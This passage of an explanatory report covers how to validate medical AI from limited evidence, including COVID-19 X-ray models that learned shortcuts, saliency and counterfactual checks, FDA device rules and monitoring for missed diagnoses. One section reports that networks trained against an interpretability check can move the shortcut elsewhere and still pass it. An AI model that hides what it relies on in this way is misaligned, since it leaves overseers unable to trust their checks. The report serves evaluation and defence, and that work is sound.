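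Small samples remain a problem in ordinary clinics. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) tested another system, DAIRET, on 1,051 patients. DAIRET identified all 25 who needed referral, but none of them had severe disease, so the study provides no direct evidence about severe cases, which matter most.

Large screening programmes can supply that evidence. Retinal Physician reports a test of eight systems on 201,438 screening visits in London, including 1,978 with proliferative disease. The systems found 95.8% to 99.5% of these, and human graders doing the first check found 96.4%. With so many cases, the uncertainty in each rate is about one percentage point or less. Seven systems did much worse in an earlier comparison on photographs of US veterans. Their overall sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and one found only 74% of proliferative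 cases. All seven were tested on the same photographs, so a buyer cannot assume that one system's trial is a good guide to another's miss rate.

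## COVID-19 X-ray models that learned the wrong features

The practices that tested IDx-DR photographed people with and without eye disease in the same way. In early 2020, researchers who wanted to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays had no set of images collected so consistently. The disease was new and few images were public, so many teams took COVID-19 X-rays from one source and X-rays of uninfected people from another.

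When X-rays of infected and uninfected patients come from two different sources, any difference between the sources also separates the two groups. If one hospital labels the left and right sides of its X-rays in a different typeface, a model can get a perfect score by recognising the typeface. Joseph Janizek, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told the university's computer science department, the Allen School (2021), that this "worst-case confounding" lets a model "recognize datasets instead of learning any true disease pathology".

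This danger was known before COVID-19. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions and showed that a network could identify which hospital an image came from.

### Good scores that did not carry over

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks the way the recent papers had and tested them on X-rays from other hospitals. Their first data set drew on 408 COVID-19 X-rays from 262 patients, mostly cropped from figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 X-rays from one US hospital. The second drew on 1,596 COVID-19 X-rays from several hospitals around Valencia, Spain, and 96,270 other X-rays from one hospital in the city.

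Networks trained on the first data set did very well on new images from it, but lost half their performance on the second, which came from Spain. The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer because they came from one region, but networks trained on them failed on the first data set in much the same way. The infected and uninfected patients in the Spanish data still came from separate archives, which hospitals had built at different times.

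DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better, so the size of the network did not explain it. The second explanation was that the disease itself looked different, since papers tend to print obvious cases while the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests. But the gap remained when the team counted only Spanish patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

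In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) reviewed 61 papers describing models for COVID-19 in chest X-rays or CT scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Their search covered papers from January to early October 2020 and found 2,212, of which 415 passed an initial screening and 61 then passed a quality check.

Of those 61 papers, 47 tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen reported an external test, but one of these used images the model had trained on. Some studies used children as the uninfected group, so a model could score well by distinguishing children from adults.

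These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that doctors rarely or never used such models on patients, because they usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Why more of the same images would not have helped

DeGrave and colleagues set aside a tenth of the first data set's COVID-19 images for testing, which comes to about 26 patients. If a network detected COVID-19 in all 26, the formula from the 29-crack test would rule out miss rates above 11%. With 2,600 patients from the same source and no misses, it would rule out miss rates above 0.12%. Both bounds would apply only to that source, so a network that relied on the typeface of the markers could meet the lower one and still miss 40% of cases at a hospital with different markers.

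Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, compared two networks trained on similar amounts of data. One learned from COVIDx, a public collection of almost 30,000 X-rays. The other learned from 25,317 X-rays from Henry Ford Health, a US hospital group, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and the same months. These are their AUCs, on which guessing scores 0.5:

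| Training data | New images from the same source | Wisconsin hospitals | Spanish hospitals | MIDRC, a collection from many institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 1.00 to 1.00 after rounding. A buyer who saw only the internal tests would have chosen the COVIDx network, which performed close to chance everywhere else. The Henry Ford result supports DeGrave and Janizek's advice in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that every hospital in a study should supply both infected and uninfected patients.

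External tests can also overstate how well a model works. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at new hospitals about as well as at familiar ones. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a model could use sex as a shortcut and pass the external test. When a model does fail, someone has to examine what it relies on to find the cause, because the score alone doesn't show it. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a similar drop, but cautions that it had too few data sources for a firm conclusion about the cause.

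### Saliency maps

A saliency map colours an image according to how much each pixel affected the network's output. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which compares an X-ray with many others:

importance of a pixel = average of (its value − its value in the comparison X-ray) × (change in output per unit change in the pixel)

The method takes this average over many comparison X-rays and over blends of each with the original. A bright letter "R" gets high importance if the comparison X-rays are dark there and brightening those pixels raises the COVID-19 score.

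Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Others highlighted the side markers, the image corners, or arrows drawn on the X-ray for publication. For one infected patient, the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Highlighted areas outside the lungs suggest that a model would give a different answer if the hospital changed its markers or positioned patients differently.

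Bright areas inside the lungs are weaker evidence in its favour. Zhang and colleagues found that the infected and uninfected X-rays in COVIDx differed in contrast and sharpness, which affect the lungs as much as the rest of the image. A map shows which areas the network used, but a radiologist still has to guess what it used in them. *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) therefore calls the map a measurement, not an explanation, and notes that researchers rarely test the explanation they draw from it.

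Checking saliency maps one at a time also takes a lot of work. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that a shortcut may appear in few images and in a different place each time. A reviewer can therefore look at dozens of maps and miss it.

Some saliency maps depend little on the network they are meant to explain. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two now-standard tests for this problem. In the first, the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This erases what the network learned, so the map should change. In the second, the tester trains a network on randomly assigned labels. That network can't learn the real task, so its maps should not pick out the features that matter for it.

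*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the methods fully passed. Many of the methods produced sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for a network that could only guess. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without having learned anything. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes a method that multiplies the network's sensitivity by the pixel values and still shows the outline of a bird after the weights are randomized. Expected gradients includes a similar multiplication, which is a reason not to rely on its maps alone.

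### Editing a suspected feature

DeGrave and colleagues tested what their maps suggested by altering the X-rays. They swapped the side markers between an image from an infected patient and one from an uninfected patient, then ran the network again. The odds it gave for COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the first image and rose by a factor of about a million for the second.

Any edit to an image can change a network's output, so they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the first image's score as much as swapping the marker did, and only four raised the second image's score more. They also tested the shoulders, which tended to sit higher in the images of infected patients. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of an uninfected patient's image multiplied the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about 700.

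This is much stronger evidence than a map because it shows that the marker changes the model's output. A model should fail validation if an irrelevant edit changes its output far more than random edits do, in enough images to affect real diagnoses.

But a tester can edit only the features they already suspect, and removing one shortcut may leave others. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which developers cut away everything except the lungs, which removed all the markers. The models still scored almost perfectly on their own data and still failed elsewhere. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that networks can use cues that people cannot see, and nobody can cut those out by hand.

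### Generated counterfactual images

DeGrave and colleagues trained an image generator to make counterfactual X-rays, which show how an uninfected patient's X-ray might have looked if the patient had been infected, and the reverse. The generator made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also changed the markers and the image borders. The classifiers usually assigned the altered images to the opposite class. They must therefore have relied on something the generator changed, but it changed several things at once, so this test alone could not show which.

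Newer generators try to change one attribute at a time. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Chest X-rays can be taken from the front or from behind, and the team made this direction an increasingly good predictor of effusion in the training data. They then used a generator to redraw each test X-ray as if it had been taken from the other direction, which should not affect the diagnosis.

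The classifier changed 11% of its answers with no planted shortcut and 47% with the strongest one. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 across all ten levels of shortcut strength, so an ordinary test would have given little warning.

The 11% is also evidence that a changed answer isn't always the classifier's error. In another of the team's tests, the generator changed the direction of the X-ray, and a separate classifier checking for effusion agreed with the original diagnosis in only 73% of images. Some of the disagreement may come from that classifier's errors, but the generator may also have accidentally added or removed fluid. *RoentMod* (2025) describes an editing tool that needs hand-drawn masks to keep it from adding unrelated features such as medical devices. Even realistic images can differ from real ones in ways people don't notice. When Zhang and colleagues compared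 one generator's X-rays with real ones, a network could use image contrast to tell them apart about 95% of the time.

Results from generated images are more convincing when someone has compared them with results from real ones. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained pneumonia classifiers on X-rays from one make of scanner. They measured how performance changed on generated images imitating a second make, then on real images from that make. The two changes had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple edits, such as sharpening. For breast scans the correlation was 0.69, and some of the losses were larger on real images than on generated ones.

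The 0.93 correlation is less impressive than it looks. Performance fell when the classifiers moved to one make of scanner and rose when they moved to the other, and predicting both directions correctly, as the generated images did, is enough to produce a high correlation. The study also reports that the test put about three-quarters of all pairs of the 18 classifiers in the right order. If every classifier followed the overall pattern, nearly all of that success came from telling the two directions apart, and the ranking within each direction was no better than chance. So the method may be useful for deciding which scanner to worry about, but the study offers little evidence that it can pick the safest classifier.

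The generator needs images from the new scanner, but nobody has to label them as healthy or diseased, so less labelled data is needed. Stammel and colleagues describe this as shifting part of the burden of data collection rather than removing it.

### Features inside the network

The checks so far use only the image that goes into the network and the score that comes out. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts the first one's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one image. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. Researchers also use the technique on general AI models.

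Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, studied a well-known shortcut. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a model may learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. The team trained a classifier on 576 patients who had both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 who had neither. They then tested it on all four combinations, including patients with a drain but no collapsed lung. Its accuracy on the worst combination was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

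The team then looked for the shortcut without using any labels for drains. The autoencoder had 12,288 features, and they kept the 120 that best separated patients with a collapsed lung from those without. They asked an AI agent, Claude Opus 5.5, to describe each one and score how irrelevant it was to the disease. The agent picked out drains, as well as heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders. When the team trained the classifier to rely less on the suspicious features, its accuracy in the worst combination was at least as high as with balanced training.

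This is impressive because nobody had to tell the agent to look for drains, but it still did not produce a usable detector. An accuracy of 56% is close to a coin toss. Each combination had only 25 test patients, so the 95% confidence interval for that accuracy (14 out of 25) runs from about 35% to 76%.

Fel and colleagues distinguish between what a network represents and what it relies on. A network may represent a drain without using it to make the diagnosis, so finding a drain feature inside the network is not enough to show a fault. The tester also has to change the feature and see whether the diagnosis changes.

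The list of features can also be incomplete. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), ten features recovered 87.8% of the original models' performance on medical tasks. A rare shortcut could be in what those ten features leave out.

Developers can also make the check unreliable by training against it. Fel and colleagues found that when training penalised a feature, the information sometimes moved to another part of the network's activity or became too complex for a simple detector to read. A model might then pass the check while still using the shortcut. Validators should therefore use a check that the developer did not use in training, for the same reason that ENIQ keeps its test flaws secret.

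### Testing the check with planted shortcuts

A mechanistic check also misses some shortcuts and raises false alarms, and testers can measure both by planting shortcuts in the training data. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. They confirmed that a network had learned the shortcut by adding it to other images and checking that more than 85% of the network's answers switched to that class. For comparison, they used normal networks whose answers switched less than 10% of the time.

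The saliency maps highlighted the tag both in networks that relied on it and in networks that did not. On hand X-rays, the team scored how closely each basic map matched an ideal one that showed only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.65 for networks that used the tag and 0.56 for normal ones. The maps helped least when the shortcut was the blur, and when a tester did not know which shortcut to look for.

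The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median score for classifiers with a planted shortcut was 4. With explanations it fell to 3, so people became more cautious but did not reject the classifiers. The median fell to 2 only when people knew about the possible shortcuts and used a method that tests for a named concept. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanation methods may reveal shortcuts the tester does not know about.

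Zhang and colleagues built a check for shortcuts in data sets and tested it on data with known answers before applying it to COVIDx. They divided 46,894 normal X-rays at random into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one, so a network trained to separate the groups could only have learned the alteration. They then tried these "shortcut detectives" on the Henry Ford data, where there should be no shortcut to detect, and on the same data with a shortcut added. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56 on the original data, and the networks separated the classes perfectly on the altered data. On COVIDx, the AUCs were 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast, which explains at least part of the COVIDx network's failure elsewhere.

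The detectives have earned some trust, but only for contrast and sharpness. They would not notice that one group consisted of children.

A tester could go further and evaluate a mechanistic check like any other inspection, by training some networks with planted shortcuts and some without, then giving them all to inspectors without revealing which were which. If the inspectors caught 29 out of 29 planted shortcuts, the check would meet the 90/95 standard for shortcuts of that kind. Training 29 networks costs far less than growing 29 cracks. Each of DeGrave's networks took about five hours to train on one graphics card, so 29 would take about six days. Varying the strength of the shortcut, as Xing and colleagues did, would give something like a POD curve. The sample may again be unrepresentative, because the next real shortcut may be nothing like a tag or a blur.

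### Could understanding replace test cases?

Some people argue that a developer who understands how a model works should need fewer test cases. Engineers at Ringhals already reason this way, using physical arguments to let a few difficult flaws represent many others. Others reply that explanations of neural networks are too unreliable for this, and experiments by Adebayo and colleagues support their objection. DeGrave and colleagues wanted to require mechanistic checks as well as external tests before clinical use.

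Failing a check is a much better reason to reject a model than passing it is to approve one. Suppose that half of all models of some type rely on a serious shortcut, and that a check finds half of those shortcuts and raises a false alarm on 10% of the other models. If the check flags a model, the chance that it has a shortcut rises from 50% to 83%. If the check finds nothing, the chance falls only to 36%. A check that found 95% of shortcuts would lower it to 5%, but nobody can claim that detection rate without testing the check. A check with many false alarms is also a poor reason to reject a model, so a suspicious saliency map should be followed by a test that edits the X-ray to see whether the model relies on the suspected shortcut.

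A well-tested check could still reduce the number of infected patients needed for validation. Suppose a regulator requires a model to detect 29 out of 29 infected patients at each of ten hospitals, 290 in total, because each hospital has its own scanners and markers. If edits and counterfactual images show that these differences hardly affect the model's output, and the same check has caught planted shortcuts of this kind, the regulator could reasonably ask for fewer patients at each hospital and pool the results. It would still need at least 29 in total to claim 90% detection.

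A model can avoid the known shortcuts and still be inaccurate, as the Henry Ford network was. Researchers found no contrast or sharpness shortcut in its training data, and it performed almost equally well at other hospitals. But with an AUC of 0.78, it would give an infected patient a lower score than an uninfected one about 22% of the time.

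## AI medical devices and how their misses come to light

A company that wanted to sell a COVID-19 X-ray model to US hospitals would normally have needed the FDA's permission. The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk, and most AI devices so far are in the middle one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. There are four main routes to market, and they require very different evidence:

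| Route | Devices it covers | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on sale | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo | Low- or moderate-risk devices with no older equivalent | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given the controls the FDA sets for that type |
| Premarket approval | High-risk devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, normally from clinical studies |
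| Humanitarian device exemption | Devices for conditions that affect no more than 8,000 people a year in the United States | Probable benefit that outweighs the risk |

Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the maker compares its device with an older one in intended use, technology and test performance. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) allows the older device to be one without AI if the new device's AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

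Comparing a new device with an older one sets a low standard if the older one performs poorly. Suppose the first device finds 90% of cancers and each successor is two percentage points worse than the one before. The fifth successor finds only 80%. A test on 100 cancers would be unlikely to detect any one of these two-point drops, because chance alone moves the result by about three points either way. Reviewers can prevent this decline by holding every successor to the first device's figure.

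The De Novo route is for devices that have no earlier equivalent to be compared with. IDx-DR went through it, and makers of later retinal devices can use IDx-DR as their comparison.

### Probable benefit for rare conditions

Congress created the humanitarian exemption for conditions so rare that a maker would struggle to recruit enough patients for a large trial or to earn back the trial's cost. The exemption frees the maker from proving that the device is effective, but the maker must show that the device will not expose patients to an unreasonable or significant risk of illness or injury, and that the probable benefit outweighs the risk, given the alternatives.

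The exemption's limit of 8,000 makes it impractical for an AI system that screens the general population for a rare disease. For a diagnostic device, FDA regulations count everyone who would be tested each year, whether or not they have the disease, so such a system would exceed the limit almost at once. If 1 in 1,000 of the people tested has the disease, 8,000 tests will include about eight patients with it. The exemption suits a tool for patients whom a specialist already suspects of having the condition.

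Even a perfect result on eight patients would rule out only miss rates above 31%, at 95% confidence. Whether that is acceptable depends on what doctors do after a negative result. If they still carry out every examination they had planned, the device can only add to the cases they find, and patients may benefit even if it misses a third of cases. If a doctor cancels a biopsy because of a negative result, the same miss rate could do serious harm. A regulator judging probable benefit from eight patients should therefore pay as much attention to the device's instructions for use as to its score.

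### What the FDA wants to see in a validation study

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices covers all four routes. According to *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, by the lawyers Yoo and Bailey, it asks makers to report sensitivity, specificity, the area under the curve and the counts of correct and incorrect results behind them. It also asks for predictive values, which are the shares of positive and negative results that are correct.

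The draft refers to repeatability and reproducibility studies as a way to quantify uncertainty. These studies check whether a patient gets the same result from a second test or from a different operator or machine. They are useful, but a device can miss the same tumour every time and still score perfectly on them. Narrowing the uncertainty about the miss rate requires testing more patients who have the disease.

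The draft also asks makers to look for differences between groups of patients, which leaves few patients in each group when the sample is small. Suppose a maker tests a device on 200 people with a disease, 20 of whom belong to one ethnic group, and the device detects the disease in 18 of those 20. The detection rate for that group is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Meeting the 90/95 standard in each of five groups would take at least 145 patients with the disease.

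Yoo and Bailey describe the FDA's concern that a model may learn correlations that hold only at particular sites or on particular scanners, which was also a concern with the COVID-19 models. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, has said developers should validate AI in the population that will use it.

The FDA intends to match testing to risk, so the guidance does not set one passing score for all devices. This is sensible because the harm from a miss varies so much. It also means that makers cannot look up the evidence threshold for a new device in the guidance, and the FDA encourages those with unfamiliar technology to discuss their plans with it early.

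The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* had put the final version on its second-priority list. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. Even the final version will contain only recommendations, so makers will be free to meet the legal requirements in another way.

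### How much evidence the authorised devices have

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries on 4 September 2026, 76% of them for radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). The earliest entry dates from 1995.

Few AI medical devices have been through the kind of trial that IDx-DR had. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched a clinical trial register and a database of medical papers for each device authorised by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward from the start of the study. Twelve had posted results, 12 had peer-reviewed publications, and three had been tested for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

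Makers may still have tested the other devices, since they can test a radiology device on stored scans and submit the results to the FDA without registering or publishing the study. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024), in *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, counted tests on past patients as well as prospective ones. They found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices, or 43%. That is a much better result than Lunde's, probably because the two studies counted different things, but it still leaves buyers of those 226 devices with no published validation to check.

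A study of how well a device detects disease can be good evidence about its misses even if nobody measured deaths. Outcomes such as deaths show whether finding the disease helped the patient.

IntuitionLabs cites a review of 691 devices in which 5.8% (about 40) were eventually recalled, mostly because of software problems. Only 1.6% (about 11) had cited a randomised trial. The review cannot show whether trials prevent recalls, because even if they made no difference, one would expect fewer than one recall among those 11 devices.

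*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined the link between validation and recalls more directly. Of 950 devices, 60 had been recalled, in 182 events, and about 43% of the events came within a year of authorisation. The recalls were concentrated among devices without reported clinical validation, which fits the idea that better testing catches faults before a device goes on sale. But validation was not randomly assigned, and companies that run clinical studies may also write better software.

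A recall also requires somebody to notice a fault. People notice when software crashes or mismeasures an organ, but software that overlooks one tumour in five may appear to work normally. The 890 devices with no recall may include some with very high miss rates.

### Changes approved in advance

The FDA has traditionally required a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, such as retraining its model. Since 2022, the law has also allowed makers to submit a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews with the original device. If a later change follows the plan, the maker can release it without a new submission.

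The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts. A company that sells software for checking photographs of moles, and wants it to work with new phone cameras, would first describe the exact changes it intends to make. It would then set out how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and install the update. Finally, it would assess the benefits and risks of the changes and explain how it will limit the risks. The FDA issued its latest version of the guidance in August 2025 (Yoo, 2025).

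This is a reasonable compromise between freezing a model permanently and letting its maker change it at will. Its weak point is the test each new version must pass. Suppose the plan requires a version to find 29 out of 29 diseased patients, and the company tries ten versions, each on fresh patients. If every version finds exactly 90% of cases, each has about a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passes is 38%. A good plan limits the number of attempts or makes the test stricter with each one. It also replaces the test patients regularly, since a company that keeps choosing the version with the best score on the same patients is in effect training on them.

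### Could monitoring replace testing before sale?

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use. It asked which measures and data sources hospitals and manufacturers rely on, when people should review the results, what should prompt closer examination, and what makes this monitoring difficult.

In a much bolder proposal for monitoring the following month, the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review, including software that detects and diagnoses cancer, if the maker already had a similar device on the market. Makers would instead monitor their products in use, train users and publish performance information.

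This has some merit. A test on a few hundred stored scans gives only a rough idea of how a device will perform at a hospital with different patients, while monitoring could in principle cover every patient at every hospital. Quicker updates would also let developers fix faults sooner. Harrison.ai pointed out in its petition that these types of device had been involved in few adverse events.

The FDA refused the exemption in April 2026, and most of the more than 45 public comments had also opposed it. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reviewed several years of 510(k) submissions for one type of detection software. It had put every one of them on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results, and many came from makers that already had an authorised product. Some of those makers may only have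 had to explain their methods better. Still, it is hard to argue from this record that having an authorised product makes a new test unnecessary.

The FDA also rejected the argument based on the small number of adverse events. In the letter quoted by *Breaking News* (2026), the agency noted that performance failures such as false positives aren't recorded as adverse events, and that its own reviews may be one reason there have been so few. RSNA, a radiologists' society, had warned that failures may be silent and appear only as missed findings or delayed diagnoses.

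Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse, since they see the same images. The FDA replied that nobody may know whether a patient has the disease until after the software has contributed to a wrong diagnosis. In breast screening, a doctor often needs a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one. The FDA confirmed its refusal in a final order in September 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* (康, 2026).

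Monitoring has otherwise moved slowly. Congress ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after they go on sale. In August 2026 the FDA issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce text or images (FDA, 2026). It had apparently authorised no such devices by June. The paper suggests that riskier devices could need more testing and monitoring, but the law firm Covington (2026) points out that it does not specify how much. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments. The 2025 draft guidance recommends, but does not require, that makers have a plan for monitoring performance.

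### Counting what nobody saw

Doctors usually recognise a false alarm within weeks, after another scan or a biopsy. A missed disease stays hidden for longer. It may come to light a year later at another hospital, where the doctor doesn't know that software had judged the earlier scan clear.

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people a year for a disease that 1% of them have. The software misses 10% of the 100 cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the healthy people. Then the hospital buys a new scanner, and the software starts to miss 55% of cases while its false-alarm rate stays the same. Here is what the hospital could count in a year, on average, with each scanner:

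| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 1,080 | 1,035 |
| Flagged patients found to have the disease | 90 | 45 |
| Misses among 1,000 negative results, chosen at random | 1.1 | 6.1 |
| Missed cases that could appear later | 10 | 55 |

An AI device's misses might not lead to any complaint reports. Makers have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, so a miss gets reported only if somebody connects a late diagnosis with an old scan and suspects the software. Reports are good at revealing dramatic or unusual failures, but they cannot give a miss rate because nobody knows what share of misses led to a report.

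The number of flags hardly helps either. It falls by 45, but it normally varies by about 30 in either direction from year to year. When a disease is rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, and the variation in their number obscures the change in real detections.

A hospital can also watch for input drift, meaning changes in the images or patients that the software receives. A program that compares the brightness and sharpness of new scans with those in the validation study could detect the new scanner on its first day, but it could not show whether the change was harmless. It also would not reveal that the software had been missing 55% of cases from the start, because the inputs would look stable.

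Counting confirmed cases works much better in this example. The count drops from 90 to 45, whereas chance would normally move it by only nine or ten. The hospital needs the results of the follow-up examinations, which it often already has. It also has to consider other explanations, since the count would drop just as much if half as many people had the disease that year. The count can reveal a change, but not how many cases the software was missing beforehand.

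To estimate the miss rate, somebody has to examine people with negative results. At a miss rate of 10%, an audit of 1,000 negatives contains about one miss. About a third of such audits would find none, which would rule out only miss rates above about 27%. Even if the hospital re-examined all 8,920 people with negative results, it would find only ten missed cases. If a scan costs $200, each miss costs about $180,000 to find.

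The examination also has to be better than the one it checks. A second radiologist who looks at the same image can find a visible tumour that the software overlooked, but not one that the image doesn't show. If the second look finds only half of the misses, the audit will underestimate the miss rate by half.

Hospitals can find more misses in an audit by using the software's scores to choose which cases to check. Suppose seven of the ten misses are in the tenth of negative results that scored closest to being flagged. An audit of those 892 people would find seven times as many misses as a random audit of the same size. But a serious fault may produce misses with very low scores, for example when the training data lacked a certain kind of tumour. The hospital should therefore audit some low-scoring cases too, and give each one more weight when estimating the miss rate because it represents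 many unaudited cases.

Linkage avoids most of the extra examinations. A health service matches every negative result with later diagnoses in a disease register and counts the people who turned out to be ill. In principle this could find all 10 or all 55 missed cases, but some patients move away and some never learn that they had the disease. Others develop it after the scan and are wrongly counted as misses. The main drawback is the delay. If a cancer takes two years to cause symptoms, the hospital may use a faulty system for two years before the misses appear in the register.

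These methods work best together. Checks of inputs and confirmed cases are quick and inexpensive enough to run continuously, and if either shows a change, the hospital can immediately audit negatives from the affected scanner. Linkage can then supply the miss rate. A maker's monitoring plan that only collects complaints does not provide a way to find misses.

### What 106,000 women could show

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that combined linkage with a fair comparison. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it. They then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

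With random assignment, researchers don't have to decide whether the AI was to blame for missing a particular cancer. Both groups should have about the same number of women whose tumours were invisible or started growing later. If AI-supported reading missed more cancers, more would turn up later in that group.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
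| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total in both rows, so with AI it is 338 out of 420. False alarms were no more common with AI. This is strong evidence that radiologists with AI find more cancers than two radiologists without it.

The evidence that screening with AI misses fewer dangerous cancers is weaker. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the counts are compatible with about 35% fewer to 18% more. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group, 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, and finding those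 raises sensitivity without preventing harm. Others might have surfaced without AI only after the roughly two years of follow-up, in which case the benefit of finding them early has yet to appear.

A trial of 106,000 women produced only 175 interval cancers to compare. If AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, a new trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. For a cancer one-tenth as common, it would need more than ten million.

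## How many miles would show that a driverless car is safe

Road deaths are even harder to count than interval cancers because so few happen per mile. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A motorist who drives 13,000 miles a year would need more than 7,000 years to cover that distance.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers.

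### 275 million miles without a death

The calculation is the same as for the 29 cracks, with miles in place of cracks and the human death rate in place of the miss rate. The number of miles needed, n, is

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components. At that level 64 million miles would be enough, but a car exactly as deadly as a human driver would pass half the time.

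Even a very safe car could fail the 275-million-mile test. A car with half the death rate of human drivers has only a 22% chance of finishing without a death, and a car with a tenth of that rate has a 74% chance. After one death, the company would need a total of about 435 million miles to make the same claim.

A clean record only supports a claim that the car is no worse than a human driver. Measuring its death rate, or showing an improvement, takes much longer:

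| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

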